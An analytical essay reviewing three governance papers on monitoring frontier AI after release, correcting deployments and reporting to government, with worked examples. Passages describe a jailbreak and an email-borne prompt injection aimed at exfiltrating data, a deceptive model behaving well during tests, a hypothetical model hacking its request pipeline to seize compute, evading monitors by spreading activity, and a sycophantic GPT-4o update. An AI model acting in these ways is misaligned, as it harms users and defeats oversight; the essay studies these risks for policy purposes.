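# Three proposals for monitoring frontier AI after release and reporting to government

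## Why regulators would need information after release: "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023)

In post-deployment monitoring, an AI developer studies how a released model behaves, what it can do and what people use it for. Reporting means sharing some of that information outside the company, here mainly with a government body. A company can monitor its models closely and report nothing. In 2023 and 2024, AI governance researchers published three papers on what developers of the most capable models should watch for after release and what they should tell governments.

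*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of the three papers, defines frontier AI models as foundation models so capable that they could pose severe risks to public safety and global security. Developers train foundation models on very broad data so that people can adapt them to many different tasks; GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT, was the usual example. The dangers the group had in mind include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. Because the definition requires only that a model "could" pose such risks, it covers models whose dangers nobody has yet established. In 2023 the group thought that no deployed model had reached the level they feared. The simplest test they considered was the amount of computation used in training. Their example threshold,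 10^26 arithmetic operations, would have cost roughly $100 million or more at the time.

How much a developer can see of a model's use depends on how people access it. A company that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access through a chatbot or a programming interface (an API) can log requests, block a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can't monitor or recall those copies.

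*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023 with 24 authors from think tanks, universities, a law firm and several AI companies. Later that year O'Brien, Ee and Williams published *Deployment Corrections*, on how a developer should restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. In 2024 Noam Kolt, one of the 24, and his colleagues published *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, on what information companies should report and to whom. The 2023 paper is by far the broadest of the three and has only about a page on monitoring after release. It matters to the other two because it argues that governments need information about released models.

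### The case for regulatory visibility

That case rests on four premises, though Anderljung and colleagues do not present them as a list: dangerous capabilities can appear or be discovered after release, the developer is usually the first to see the evidence, companies left to themselves will not share enough of it, and a regulator who has the evidence can act on it.

Most of their effort goes into the first premise, by way of what they call the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computation, parameters and data. Particular skills can improve much more abruptly, and their examples range from modular arithmetic to answering questions in Farsi. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might be good at. And people keep finding ways to get more out of a model that is already on the market. Anderljung and colleagues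 tabulate five of them:

| Technique | How it raises capability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on data for one task changes the model's parameters | Training on labelled propaganda so that the model can detect it |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The user tells the model to work through a problem in steps | Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question |
| External tool use | The model calls on other software while answering | A calculator or a search engine |
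| Automated prompt engineering | A language model writes and searches through prompts to find better ones | Inferring an instruction from sample inputs and outputs |
| Foundation model programs | Programmers build the model into a larger program by standard means | LangChain, a framework for such applications |

Only fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The other four can make a clean test result out of date even though the model is the same one the developer tested.

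The deployment safety problem is that safeguards do not reliably prevent harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the refusal. Attackers can also hide instructions in material the model reads. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient may contain instructions for an AI assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Harm often depends on context that developers cannot see in advance, since the same copywriting skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. A developer who does not know all of a model's capabilities also has to guard against dangers it has not identified.

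Another reason is the proliferation problem, the spread of models beyond the companies that built them. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse such a model than can build it. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMa model in February 2023, users posted the parameters on public websites within a week. Imitating a model takes longer. An outside group released an open model comparable to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, two years after DeepMind announced it in November 2020. A warning to regulators is therefore most useful while one company still controls the model.

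Anderljung and colleagues conclude that rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals or power stations, will miss some of the worst risks, because the dangerous user may be a criminal whom no sector regulator supervises. Governments would therefore have to look at the developers. But a regulator who does not understand the technology or know who is building it may choose the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. They call this knowledge regulatory visibility, and they thought governments had little of it.

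### What would reach government, and what would stay in the company

"Frontier AI Regulation" describes four modest ways for regulators to learn more about frontier AI, nearly all worded as things they "could" do. Regulators could set up a framework for companies to voluntarily disclose information about their models and how they develop them. They could make such disclosures compulsory and add reporting requirements. They could audit companies against safety standards, directly or through third parties. They could also protect whistleblowers who bring safety-critical information to the authorities.

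The paper also describes three more specific ways for regulators to get information. A supervisory authority could require companies to report some things unprompted, "such as accidents above a certain level of severity". It says outside auditors and red teams (testers who attack a model to find its faults) should publish their results or pass them to an appropriate regulator, with due care for privacy, trade secrets and the risk of spreading dangerous knowledge. The paper also discusses requiring a government licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, like those in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing. Licence holders in those industries typically have to report to the government regularly, so frontier AI licence holders presumably would too.

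"Frontier AI Regulation" assigns the monitoring itself to developers. They should follow how users build on their APIs and keep up with publications on new enhancement techniques. They should repeat a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. They should also create pathways for incident reporting, tighten safeguards promptly if a model moves to a higher risk level, and keep the legal and technical ability to roll a model back at short notice. All of this stays inside the company, and even the incident reports are meant for the developer's own continuing risk assessment.

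"Frontier AI Regulation" argues that regulators need information after release, but its reporting proposal is incomplete. Suppose a quarterly assessment finds that a released model can now help design a pathogen. Under the paper's proposals, the developer would reassess the deployment and restrict it, but nobody is told to inform the government. A regulator might learn of the finding through an audit, a whistleblower or a general reporting rule, if one existed. However, the paper does not list reportable facts, set a deadline or define a severe accident. It also does not choose an agency, a decision it describes in a footnote as very important. These omissions are understandable in a white paper meant to start a discussion, but nobody could comply with the reporting proposal as written because its requirements are not yet definite.

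The paper is more exact about how risk should govern release. It sketches four levels:

- Where severe risk is extremely unlikely, even allowing for substantial later enhancement, frontier regulation would add no restrictions. The example is a chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology.
- Where tests find no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty, the developer would limit the transfer of the model's parameters to high-risk parties and watch carefully for new techniques that make the model more dangerous.
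- Where some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer would release the model behind strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and stringent monitoring. An assistant that can help create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, belongs here.
- Where the developer cannot confidently contain a severe risk, it would not release the model at all, and would consider deleting it.

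Monitoring matters most on the second level. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, a model whose risk is uncertain could move down to the first level and lose its extra restrictions. This is a sensible way to keep precautions from becoming permanent, but it treats a lack of reported problems as evidence of safety. That evidence is reassuring only if someone searched hard for problems, and the company doing the searching benefits from finding none. New techniques may also reveal problems after the period ends. In the paper's example of a late discovery, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, years after the model's first release.

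### How well the premises hold

The claim that capabilities jump was already in dispute when the paper came out. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had argued that sudden "emergence" is largely an artifact of how researchers score models. If a model adds numbers whose sum has ten digits, and gets each digit right independently half the time, it will get the whole sum right about once in a thousand tries. At 90% accuracy per digit it succeeds about a third of the time, and at 99% about nine times in ten. A test that accepts only perfect answers would therefore show almost no progress and then a leap, even if accuracy per digit had improved steadily.

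In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with whether a car crashes. They add that even if a smoother measure would have predicted the jump, people often do not know beforehand which measure that is. For example, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem might count as nearly right because it is numerically close, or because the model made only one wrong step. The second reply is better. In the first, they concede that the jump may come from the scoring, which a good forecaster could allow for.

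The case for reporting depends little on who is right in this dispute. The first premise requires only that developers fail to find everything before release, and they can miss a capability even if it grows smoothly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, offers more recent support in an analysis of how to choose the target of regulation. Powerful systems now combine several models with other software, known as scaffolding, and their capabilities and risks come partly from that scaffolding and from the computing power used to run them. Testing a bare model before release therefore does not test what customers will build with it. This is an argument about how the systems work, and a documented case of a dangerous capability that surfaced only after release would be stronger evidence. The Carnegie Endowment also challenges the 2023 paper by concluding that regulators should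 not choose their targets by the characteristics of models, such as training computation, at all.

The developer of a model hosted on its own servers will plausibly see the evidence first. This is less plausible for open-weight models, and even with hosted models an outsider may see it first, as the GPT-3 example shows. Anderljung and colleagues mostly take the premise for granted. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same people, is more open about its assumptions, which include that regulators have limited expertise and access to information and that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. It proposes that governments begin with broad principles and closely oversee how companies apply them, then move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. This approach would make the missing list of reportable facts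 easier to defend, but it would also make visibility more urgent, because a regulator cannot judge how a company applies a principle without knowing what the company is doing.

"Frontier AI Regulation" states several times that self-regulation will probably not be enough, but gives little argument for this. In Lawfare in January 2024, Anderljung and his co-author Anton Korinek pointed to the recent turmoil at OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. That episode shows that a company's internal governance can break down, but it is not an example of a company withholding evidence of danger. The general argument about incentives is stronger. A report may bring a developer bad publicity, restrictions or a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Some critics of the "frontier" framing agree that voluntary measures fall short.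 In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues describe the high-level commitments and non-binding codes that governments obtained as far out of proportion to the problem those governments said they were solving.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes letting regulators fine offenders, name them publicly and, in the worst cases, exclude them from the market. It also acknowledges that a regulator without expert staff will come to depend on the companies it oversees.

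### The objections

Much of the criticism has been about who wrote the paper. Four of the 24 authors list OpenAI among their affiliations, two list Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A note on the first page says that being listed as an author does not imply endorsement of every claim, or endorsement by an employer. However, OpenAI also published the paper on its own site, according to Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase. Within three weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and by September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that the government had let the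 industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term.

Stilgoe was not quite right about the origin of "frontier AI", since Making Science Public found the term in Chinese news reports from 2018, with a fairly neutral meaning. The 2023 paper added the association with danger. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term, and *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), on Schneier on Security, objects that the idea of a frontier has long been used in America to justify conquest and exploitation. The term has stuck anyway, and California's statute on the most capable models defines a "frontier model", as Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A different name would not change the case for reporting. Stilgoe's other worry, that officials will attend to speculative dangers and neglect harms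 people already suffer, does bear on reporting, because a duty confined to frontier models will not produce reports about anything else.

The most sustained attack came from Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, and began as a review that the paper's authors had agreed to. Anderljung and Jade Leung of OpenAI supplied drafts, and another author, Yonadav Shavit, helped strengthen the critique. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A government that insists on safe models must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow access only through a restricted service. Howard argues that people inside the few permitted companies would then hold far more power than everyone else, and that this gap would widen as AI became more capable. Rivals would steal the models or train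 their own. He adds that a licensing board would be worth capturing, because it would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world. Since a model nobody uses cannot hurt anyone, Howard would regulate how people use AI and not its development.

That last step overlooks what can happen before release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before then, and that companies use models internally well before they sell them. The argument about power is harder to answer, and people still make it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are beginning to decide who can work at the frontier. The companies are imposing these restrictions themselves, which suggests that power can concentrate even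 without a licensing board.

Before the paper appeared, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued against licensing in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argue that malicious developers will ignore the rule, and that falling costs will soon leave too many developers to police. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they put the cost of Falcon, then among the best open models, at under $1 million. They think requiring a licence for models above some threshold of computation would delay the problem by a few years at most, while shielding established firms from competition.

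Anderljung and colleagues anticipated many of these objections. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They suggest guarding against capture with independent expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and "cooling off" periods before regulators can work for the companies they supervised. They admit that compliance costs slow innovation, but tentatively expect that rules aimed at a few large systems would let smaller firms build on those systems with more confidence. They mostly ask questions about abuse by governments, such as where the authority should sit and what checks it needs. They give only two sentences to centralisation, the objection Howard considered decisive, and call for powers against abuses of market dominance and public support for access to low-risk AI.

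Most of these objections are to licensing. A duty to report serious accidents keeps nobody out of the market and gives no board a veto over new models. It falls mainly on the large companies that a licence might protect. Howard even favours some compulsory disclosure, for instance when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. Two of the objections apply to reporting as well. First, a developer who would ignore a licence requirement would also ignore a reporting rule, and if training becomes cheap enough, there will be too many developers for any regulator to hear from. Anderljung and colleagues say that a different approach might then be needed. Second, companies could capture the reporting process, because whoever decides what counts as a severe accident decides how much the government hears. The 2023 paper left that decision open, and the companies know far more about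 their models than anyone else involved.

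## Watching a deployed model and alerting government: "Deployment Corrections" (2023)

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers monitor their released models, but said little about what a company should do when it finds something dangerous. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, addresses that question. It borrows heavily from cybersecurity, where companies assume that some attacks will succeed and plan for them.

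A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use because the model has proved dangerous or someone is using it dangerously. "Deployment Corrections" deals with catastrophic risks, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Like Anderljung and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues expect some of these risks to appear only after release. This is partly because a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well during it, and partly because developers keep updating models after release.

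The paper sorts deployment corrections into five classes:

| Class | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocks particular people or groups, or keeps access only for those on an approved list (an "allowlist") | Disabling the account of someone designing a pathogen |
| Frequency limits | Caps how much people or programs can use the model | Allowing fewer prompts per hour, to slow the production of misinformation |
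| Capability limits | Removes or weakens a feature | Filtering out code that looks like malware |
| Use-case limits | Forbids or prevents certain applications | Banning the model from self-driving cars |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts its power or destroys it | Pulling the model from the market until independent reviewers approve its return |

Developers can combine these measures. For instance, a company could stop customers from fine-tuning a model but still allow it for outside auditors on an allowlist. Having several options matters because a company that can only switch everything off will hesitate to act on early evidence.

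### The four stages

O'Brien and colleagues adapt their procedure from a US government guide to handling computer security incidents. The procedure has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

During preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong and sets triggers, the conditions that will start a response. In the paper's example, the threat is a model that makes biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is evidence that someone has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless one that takes similar skills to design. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. The safety-critical customers also need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator,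 in case they lose access too.

The response plan has to specify who may act. Some corrections should be automatic, because nobody can recall a pathogen design once the model has sent it. For other corrections, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies consider sharing the authority, as Toyota did by letting any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line.

For the monitoring stage, the paper names five inputs:

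- regular tests of the deployed model for dangerous capabilities
- automatic scanning of prompts and outputs for worrying material, such as viral genome sequences
- checks on the model's internal processing while it produces an answer, a technique then in its infancy
- reports of faults from auditors, red teams and academic researchers
- reports of incidents from users, the news, social media and incident databases

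Analysts then separate real incidents from false alarms and approved activity, such as a security test, and pass the serious ones to senior staff. The paper describes three hypothetical incidents, and in all of them people outside the company provide much of the warning: journalists in one, Twitter users in another and customers in Case 3, which is worked through below.

In the execution stage, the company contains the damage and then fixes the cause. Disabling one account may contain an incident, but the fix may require retraining the model. If the user has already circulated a pathogen design, containment has failed, though tighter access may still prevent a similar incident. In the recovery stage, the company decides whether to restore the model, compensates customers and reviews why it missed the danger. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that has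 shown it can cause a catastrophe, and accept that some models should never be restored.

### When government hears

The procedure involves government before, during and after an incident. Beforehand, developers should share their safety practices, including their threat models, triggers and tools for carrying out corrections, with government and industry partners. They should also set up lines of communication with the agencies that would handle each kind of threat, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for cyberattacks or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for a biological incident.

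The paper also raises the stronger possibility that governments could require developers to submit their security and response plans to an agency, with severe penalties for failing to comply. Officials could then check the plans before anything went wrong. Applicants for a US nuclear operating licence already have to file emergency plans, and chemical plants covered by federal security rules had to submit site security plans, which the Department of Homeland Security could reject. O'Brien and colleagues set out what a response plan should contain, including the risk scenarios, the triggers, the members of the response team and who may order a correction, but they do not say how officials should judge the plans.

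"Deployment Corrections" says that once a company has confirmed an incident, it should "immediately" alert "relevant government entities and/or industry partners". Under that wording, a company could comply by alerting only its competitors. The paper's main example of a body to alert is CISA, which already works with companies during cyberattacks and could help to protect infrastructure. Afterwards, developers should alert regulators and other developers "as appropriate", especially when other companies' models are likely to have the same dangerous capability. The paper leaves the definition of an incident to future research.

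An appendix, which draws on unpublished work by the researcher Lennart Heim, describes how cloud computing companies, whose machines run most large AI deployments, could help. They could report how much AI computing each customer uses and check the identity of anyone renting a lot of it, such as a new customer who wants more than 1,000 chips for three months. Governments could have a "phone line" to these companies for emergencies. After an incident, the companies could help identify who was running the model and switch it off.

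"Deployment Corrections" proposes that developers give government plans, alerts and lessons, but not regular statistics on who uses a model and for what. The closest it comes to routine usage data is the cloud companies' figures, which measure computing rather than what people do with a model. A government that received everything on the list would hear about emergencies but know little about ordinary use, so it would have trouble judging whether an incident was isolated or part of a trend.

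### Case 3 and its trigger

In Case 3, a user asks Model D, which has been on the market for a week and has internet access, to develop a universal antiviral. The copy of the model working on this task concludes that it needs more computing power. It hacks into the system that carries customers' requests to other copies, replaces some of the requests with parts of its own task, and reads the results. Those customers get answers unrelated to what they asked.

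Between 1am and 2am about 15% of requests get unrelated answers, and over the next hour the figure rises to about 30%. People see only a tenth of these answers, because the rest go straight into other software. The company has set the API to shut down automatically for everyone except a few essential users when 3% of responses are unsatisfactory.

O'Brien and colleagues do not work through the arithmetic. The numbers are consistent if the 3% is a share of all responses, everyone who sees a bad answer marks it as unsatisfactory, and nobody marks a good one. These assumptions are generous, so the table also shows the result if only half of the people who see a bad answer mark it.

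| Unrelated answers | Marked, if everyone who sees one marks it | Marked, if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 30% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% |

Even on the generous reading, the company reaches its limit only at about 3am, when nearly a third of all answers are wrong. A trigger based on complaints detects only a tenth of the wrong answers. If half the people who see a wrong answer complain, the error rate has to reach 60% before the trigger fires. If fewer than three in ten complain, it never fires, even if every answer is wrong. The company could instead count complaints as a share of the answers people see. Assuming that people also see a tenth of the good answers, that share would be up to 15% in the first hour, five times the limit.

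Government learns of the problem even later. By 5am the security team has examined the odd requests, confirmed with a few customers that they had not sent them, and concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and decides on a full shutdown. The team then alerts its contacts in government and at the cloud providers, at least four hours after the wrong answers began and about two hours after the company cut off most of its customers. If the automatic limit had also triggered an alert, it would have gone out at 3am.

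The 5am alert would also have described an ordinary hack. Tests show only later that the model itself was responsible, which is the finding a government would most need. The developer then shares the details with "other frontier AI developers, relevant policy groups, and industry bodies". Perhaps the last two were meant to include regulators, but that is not explicit in the case.

### The objections

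The largest gap in the proposal, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract, is that deployment corrections cannot reach open-weight or stolen models. They recommend that developers keep control of their models, secure them well and look for ways to give researchers access without releasing the weights. For models already outside the developer's control, they rely on cloud companies, since running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware. That might stop a big operation, but it would do little about a small group with its own machines. The gap also affects models that developers still control. In another of the paper's hypothetical incidents, attackers use a leaked model to work out how to defeat the safeguards of a better one, and the developer has to withdraw the better model entirely.

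False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Security analysts who get too many alerts start to ignore them, and an oversensitive automatic trigger could shut down a model unnecessarily. The paper proposes grading both alerts and responses, so that weak evidence is enough to start filtering outputs but only strong evidence starts a shutdown. Companies should also record their false alarms and missed incidents and use these records to adjust the triggers. This is sensible, but Case 3 shows how hard it is to choose a numerical threshold in advance.

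Skilled attackers may also evade monitoring, for example by spreading their activity over a long period so that no single event looks alarming, and an advanced model might do the same. O'Brien and colleagues have less to offer against this problem. They recommend heavy investment in security, and say developers should consider not releasing, or not even training, models that improve offensive capabilities until they have much better safeguards. With this last recommendation, they effectively concede that corrections are not enough on their own.

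The commercial objection is harder to answer because it applies even when the monitoring works. A company that withdraws a model loses revenue and may break its customers' products, while less careful rivals take the business. The problem grows the longer a model has been available, as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contracts that allow for emergency restrictions, refunds, and fallbacks to older models. They also mention government incentives and a mutual insurance pool, like those in shipping, that would cover part of a company's losses. These measures would make withdrawal cheaper but wouldn't stop rivals from staying on the market. The paper relies on industry agreements and perhaps international rules for that.

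Companies sometimes accept such costs. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. But no customers depended on the model yet.

### Two real corrections

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on Friday 25 April and staff watched early use and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions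 given to the model in every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The correction went well. OpenAI acted within days, used a mild measure while it prepared a stronger one, and had an older version ready as a fallback. The failure came earlier, when OpenAI released the update without testing it for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A complaint trigger like the one in Case 3 would have worked poorly here, because users don't complain about a fault they enjoy.

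OpenAI's account does not mention alerting any government. It is unclear whether the 2023 framework would have required an alert, because it concerns catastrophes, although OpenAI did link the behaviour to mental health risks.

In a 2026 case, information passed from the government to the developer instead. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from the new models Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic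 understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said they had offered only verbal evidence.

The order restricted who could use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues had warned that user restrictions may depend on knowing who the customers are. Two weeks later, officials allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, which was in effect an allowlist (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days by Axios's count (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

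The dispute was partly about what evidence should trigger a recall. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argued that a narrow weakness in the safeguards did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. If the two sides had agreed in advance on what counted as sufficient evidence, as the preparation stage recommends, they would at least have had a shared standard for judging the weakness.

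The episode is also relevant to the worry about rivals. Several other models that Anthropic (2026) tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the shutdown took little away from attackers. A government can spread the commercial cost more evenly than a company acting alone. In this case, officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But a government cannot limit access to models that people have already downloaded.

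### What companies have promised

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) listed post-deployment monitoring and incident response among the gaps in the voluntary commitments that leading developers made in July 2023. Many companies have since published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%.

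On escalation and incident response, the chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, partly because it promised regular safety drills. Anthropic, the Emirati company G42 and xAI each scored 50%. xAI's plan was more detailed than the other two but left every step to the company's discretion. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. On monitoring for new kinds of risk after release, nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. On sharing information with governments and other companies, Anthropic and G42 scored 90% because they made specific promises, while OpenAI scored 10%.

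These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may respond to incidents better than its framework suggests. But governments have little other evidence of whether a company will notify them, and some of the promises have weakened. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues found that by August the wording had become "we may notify".

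## What a report contains and who receives it: "Responsible Reporting" (2024)

O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with emergencies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more regular reporting, in which developers would share much of the information even when nothing had gone wrong. Its main contribution is to match each kind of information to the people who should receive it. Noam Kolt, the lead author, did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his nine co-authors worked.

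"Responsible Reporting" (2024) sets out three goals for reporting. The first is to inform governments, companies and outside experts about new risks. The second is to improve safety practices at AI companies. Developers could learn from one another's failures, and outside scrutiny should push careless companies to invest more in safety. The third is to give officials the information they need to respond to new dangers. For example, if a developer reported that its model had gained new hacking skills, government experts could propose further tests.

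Kolt and colleagues sort the information into three categories:

| Category | What developers report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical details of current models; current and upcoming training runs; current and expected applications, with usage trends and statistics | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Risk assessments from before and after release; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
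| Mitigations | Alignment techniques, safeguards and monitoring; security standards, customer screening and other internal controls, including cases where they failed | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. Alignment techniques are methods for making a model behave as its developer intends. Usage statistics go only to government because "Responsible Reporting" treats information about development and deployment as commercially sensitive.

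A government body that receives reports should be able to keep them secret, understand them, act on them and remain impartial. The US candidates include the AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council and the Federal Trade Commission, and different agencies might receive different information. The independent experts would come from universities and civil society and would advise officials on what to ask for. They would need to have knowledge that government lacks and be good at spotting how someone could abuse a system.

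A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. This principle of reciprocity gives companies a reason to join, but it also withholds warnings from developers that stay out, which may have the weakest safeguards. Kolt and colleagues do not say how much a company must contribute, so a developer could hand over something trivial and receive everyone else's findings. They also leave open when companies should report, which could be a fixed number of days before or after release, or whenever a model reaches some level of risk.

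### One misuse, three readers

Suppose a user poses as a vaccine researcher, gets round a model's refusals and obtains instructions for making a controlled pathogen. The developer notices and closes the account. The biosecurity appendix to "Responsible Reporting" lists what a developer could report, and we can use that list to work out what each recipient would read.

The government would get the fullest account. Officials would learn which biology papers and datasets were used in training, how the developer had improved the model's biological skills, and who the intended users were. They would also receive the record of the misuse, the results of earlier tests for dangerous capabilities, and a description of the safeguards. They would know which company had sent the report, but the company could limit the most dangerous details to certain agencies.

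A rival developer that took part in the scheme would learn about the misuse, the test results and the safeguards, but not about the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data. The report might also leave out the reporting company's name. The rival could use the report to check whether its own model could be misused in the same way.

The appendix asks developers how much their models improve on existing methods that do not involve AI. An outside expert, perhaps a virologist, would receive much the same information as the rival, but could use it to tell officials whether the user had obtained anything that was not already in a textbook.

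The categories overlap even in this fairly simple case. The list of biology data used in training goes only to government, but decisions to include or exclude papers on dangerous biology count as mitigations, so rivals may read about them. A rival could work out part of the list from those decisions.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique can be both a safeguard and a capability, but they offer no rule for deciding who should receive it. For example, a new alignment technique might stop a model from helping with pathogens and also make it better at following customers' instructions. It should go to other developers if it counts as a safeguard, because it would make their models safer, but only to government if it counts as a capability, because it gives the company a commercial advantage. A company that classifies its own techniques has an obvious reason to call them capabilities.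 One compromise would be to tell rivals what a technique achieves and where it fails, and give the full method only to government.

### Why developers might refuse

Kolt and colleagues' replies to objections depend partly on whether reporting is voluntary. For a voluntary scheme, they propose differential disclosure, anonymised reports and a deposit that companies pay on joining. If reporting is part of a regulatory regime, they would add safe harbors, funding for the agencies that receive the reports, and penalties for misreporting.

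To address the fear of losing trade secrets, "Responsible Reporting" proposes differential disclosure, which means giving different recipients different parts of the information. This protects fairly well against direct disclosure to rivals, apart from the overlaps above. But it also gathers many companies' secrets in government, where rivals may look for them. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, note that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request US government records, has largely become a legal form of corporate espionage. The Act exempts trade secrets, but developers would probably want explicit protection in any reporting law.

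Kolt and colleagues propose limiting damage to a company's reputation by removing its name from reports to rivals and experts. They admit that readers may still be able to guess the name. With so few companies at the frontier, I expect they often will, especially after an incident has been in the news. Anonymity is more useful for a report of a new jailbreak that works on many models.

Legal liability is a more serious obstacle. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI faces a class action over the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company in that position will hesitate to write down what went wrong. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbors, like those in environmental and financial regulation, to protect companies from liability that arises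 from taking part. The protection would have to be narrow, keeping the report out of court but still letting victims sue over the harm. Otherwise, a company could escape a lawsuit by reporting the accident. Only a law can change liability, so a voluntary scheme cannot offer even this narrow protection.

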